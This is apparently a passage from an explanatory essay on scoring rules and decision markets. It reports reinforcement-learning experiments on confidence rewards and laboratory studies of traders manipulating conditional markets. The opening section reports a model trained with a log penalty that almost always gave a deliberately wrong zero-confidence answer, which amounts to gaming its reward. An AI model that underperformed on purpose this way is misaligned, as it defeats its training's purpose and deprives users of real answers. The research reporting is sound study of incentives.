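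The model stayed accurate when the Brier reward could adjust only its assessment of its answer, not the answer itself. It was right 62.0% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.08. This setup resembles Oesterheld's proposal to have one agent recommend an action and another forecast its outcome, except that one model does both jobs.

A log penalty should also encourage wrong answers. With a bonus of 1, an honest model's expected reward is negative unless its confidence in its best answer is at least about 65%. Below that, it does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns exactly 0.

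In one experiment, a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and was asked to predict the next draw. It could also give an answer that was certain to be wrong and report zero confidence in it. When trained with the log penalty, the model gave this answer almost every time and had an accuracy of zero. When trained with the Brier penalty, it made real predictions, was right 34.4% of the time, and had a calibration error of 0.02.

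However, the log penalty did not cause a collapse on HotpotQA. The model was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 62.1% under the Brier penalty, and its calibration error was 0.07. It apparently failed to learn a strategy that would have earned more on hard questions, much as most of Wang and Pfeiffer's agents failed to learn the profitable lie. One possible reason for the difference is that the prediction task's instructions offered a deliberately wrong answer, so the model didn't have to discover that option itself there. Damani and colleagues think the outcome depends on the data and model size.

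The researchers also tested a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for declining to answer. Under this reward, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, so it has no reason to distinguish 60% confidence from 90%. When they later required this model to answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error was 0.31.

### Human traders

People may notice a profitable lie by thinking about the rules, without first finding it by chance. Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, tested this with 398 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person traded alone for eight rounds in two markets, one per urn. Each urn held 100 balls, either 32 or 68 of them black, and the principal wanted to draw a black one. The trader knew what was in both urns.

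The experiment made it easy for participants to discover that they could gain by lying. The trading screen showed the expected payment in each market, and the researchers excluded nearly half of the applicants for failing a test on the rules. On average, manipulation paid about five times as much as honesty.

The researchers compared the max rule with three alternatives. The principal drew from both urns in the first, tossed a coin to choose an urn in the second, and used a lottery in the third. The lottery favoured the urn with the higher price, more strongly when the price gap was larger.

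In rounds where lying could be profitable under the max rule, the price errors in the two markets added up to about 33 percentage points when traders had no influence on the choice. The total was nearly 6 points higher under both the max rule and the price-based lottery. In the other rounds, the decision rule made no significant difference. People therefore manipulated prices, but much less than they could have. Mistakes about which urn was better became more common over the eight rounds, but not significantly faster where lying was profitable, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that people were learning to lie.

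| | Both urns | Coin toss | Price-based lottery | Max rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse urn has the higher price | 17.4% | 18.9% | 21.5% | 21.8% |
| Principal takes the worse urn | – | 50.0% | 40.2% | 21.8% |

Teschner and colleagues conclude that random choice does more harm than manipulation. But their lottery doesn't test the theorem about weighted scores, because their article doesn't describe dividing the payments by the chance of selection. Without this step, traders still have a reason to lie, so it isn't surprising that they did.

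The lottery also took the trailing urn unusually often, about a third of the time, judging from the figures. If the principal had taken the trailing urn in only 1% of cases, and weighted scores had made traders as honest as they were under the coin toss, the principal would have taken the worse urn 19.5% of the time, less often than under the max rule. The experiment doesn't show whether weighted scores would make people that honest.

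In a second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs, and both members of each pair knew what was in the urns. This time the max rule produced no more errors than a coin toss, and Teschner and colleagues conclude that a second trader eliminates manipulation. A second trader can profit by undoing a lie, but this experiment was much smaller than the first, and its estimate is consistent with anything from 10 points less error under the max rule to 9 points more. That range includes the first experiment's increase of nearly 6 points, so manipulation may have continued undetected.

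A market also has no information to combine when its traders already know everything about both urns. *Experimental testing of old and new hypotheses in economics* (Forsell, 2016) studied how accurately decision markets forecast under different combinations of payment and decision rules. Decision markets were less accurate than ordinary prediction markets whichever rules they used, probably because they were more complicated. Traders had to bet on which of five ranges a number would fall into.

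*An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets* (ElKashef, 2023) used a simpler task to test whether people respond to the incentives that weighting creates. In a laboratory experiment with 96 participants, groups of four traded on whether each of two urns was red or blue. A red urn held eight red balls and two blue ones, and a blue urn held two red and eight blue. Two traders each saw one ball from the first urn, and the other two each saw one from the second. If both balls from an urn were red, a market that combined the information correctly would give that urn a 94.1% chance of being red.

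Some groups traded under the max rule and others under a lottery that chose the leading urn with probability 0.75. The lottery used weighted shares like Wang and Pfeiffer's, so a correct share in the chosen urn paid $1.33 if that urn was leading and $4 otherwise. A third set traded in two ordinary prediction markets, where the principal revealed both urns.

ElKashef finds that decision markets combine traders' private information, and that how well they do so depends on whether the decision rule gives traders an incentive to be honest. This result supports the theory more directly than the earlier experiments because the lottery included the division by the chance of selection.

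The comparison with the max rule may reflect more than the temptation to steer the choice. Traders received new play money each round, and any they didn't spend was worthless. Under the max rule, shares in the rejected urn paid nothing, so traders had a reason to spend all their money on the urn they expected the principal to take. Hanson's markets would have refunded money spent on the rejected urn. The payments were also modest because the lottery was far from the max rule, and people might react quite differently to a 1% chance of $100.
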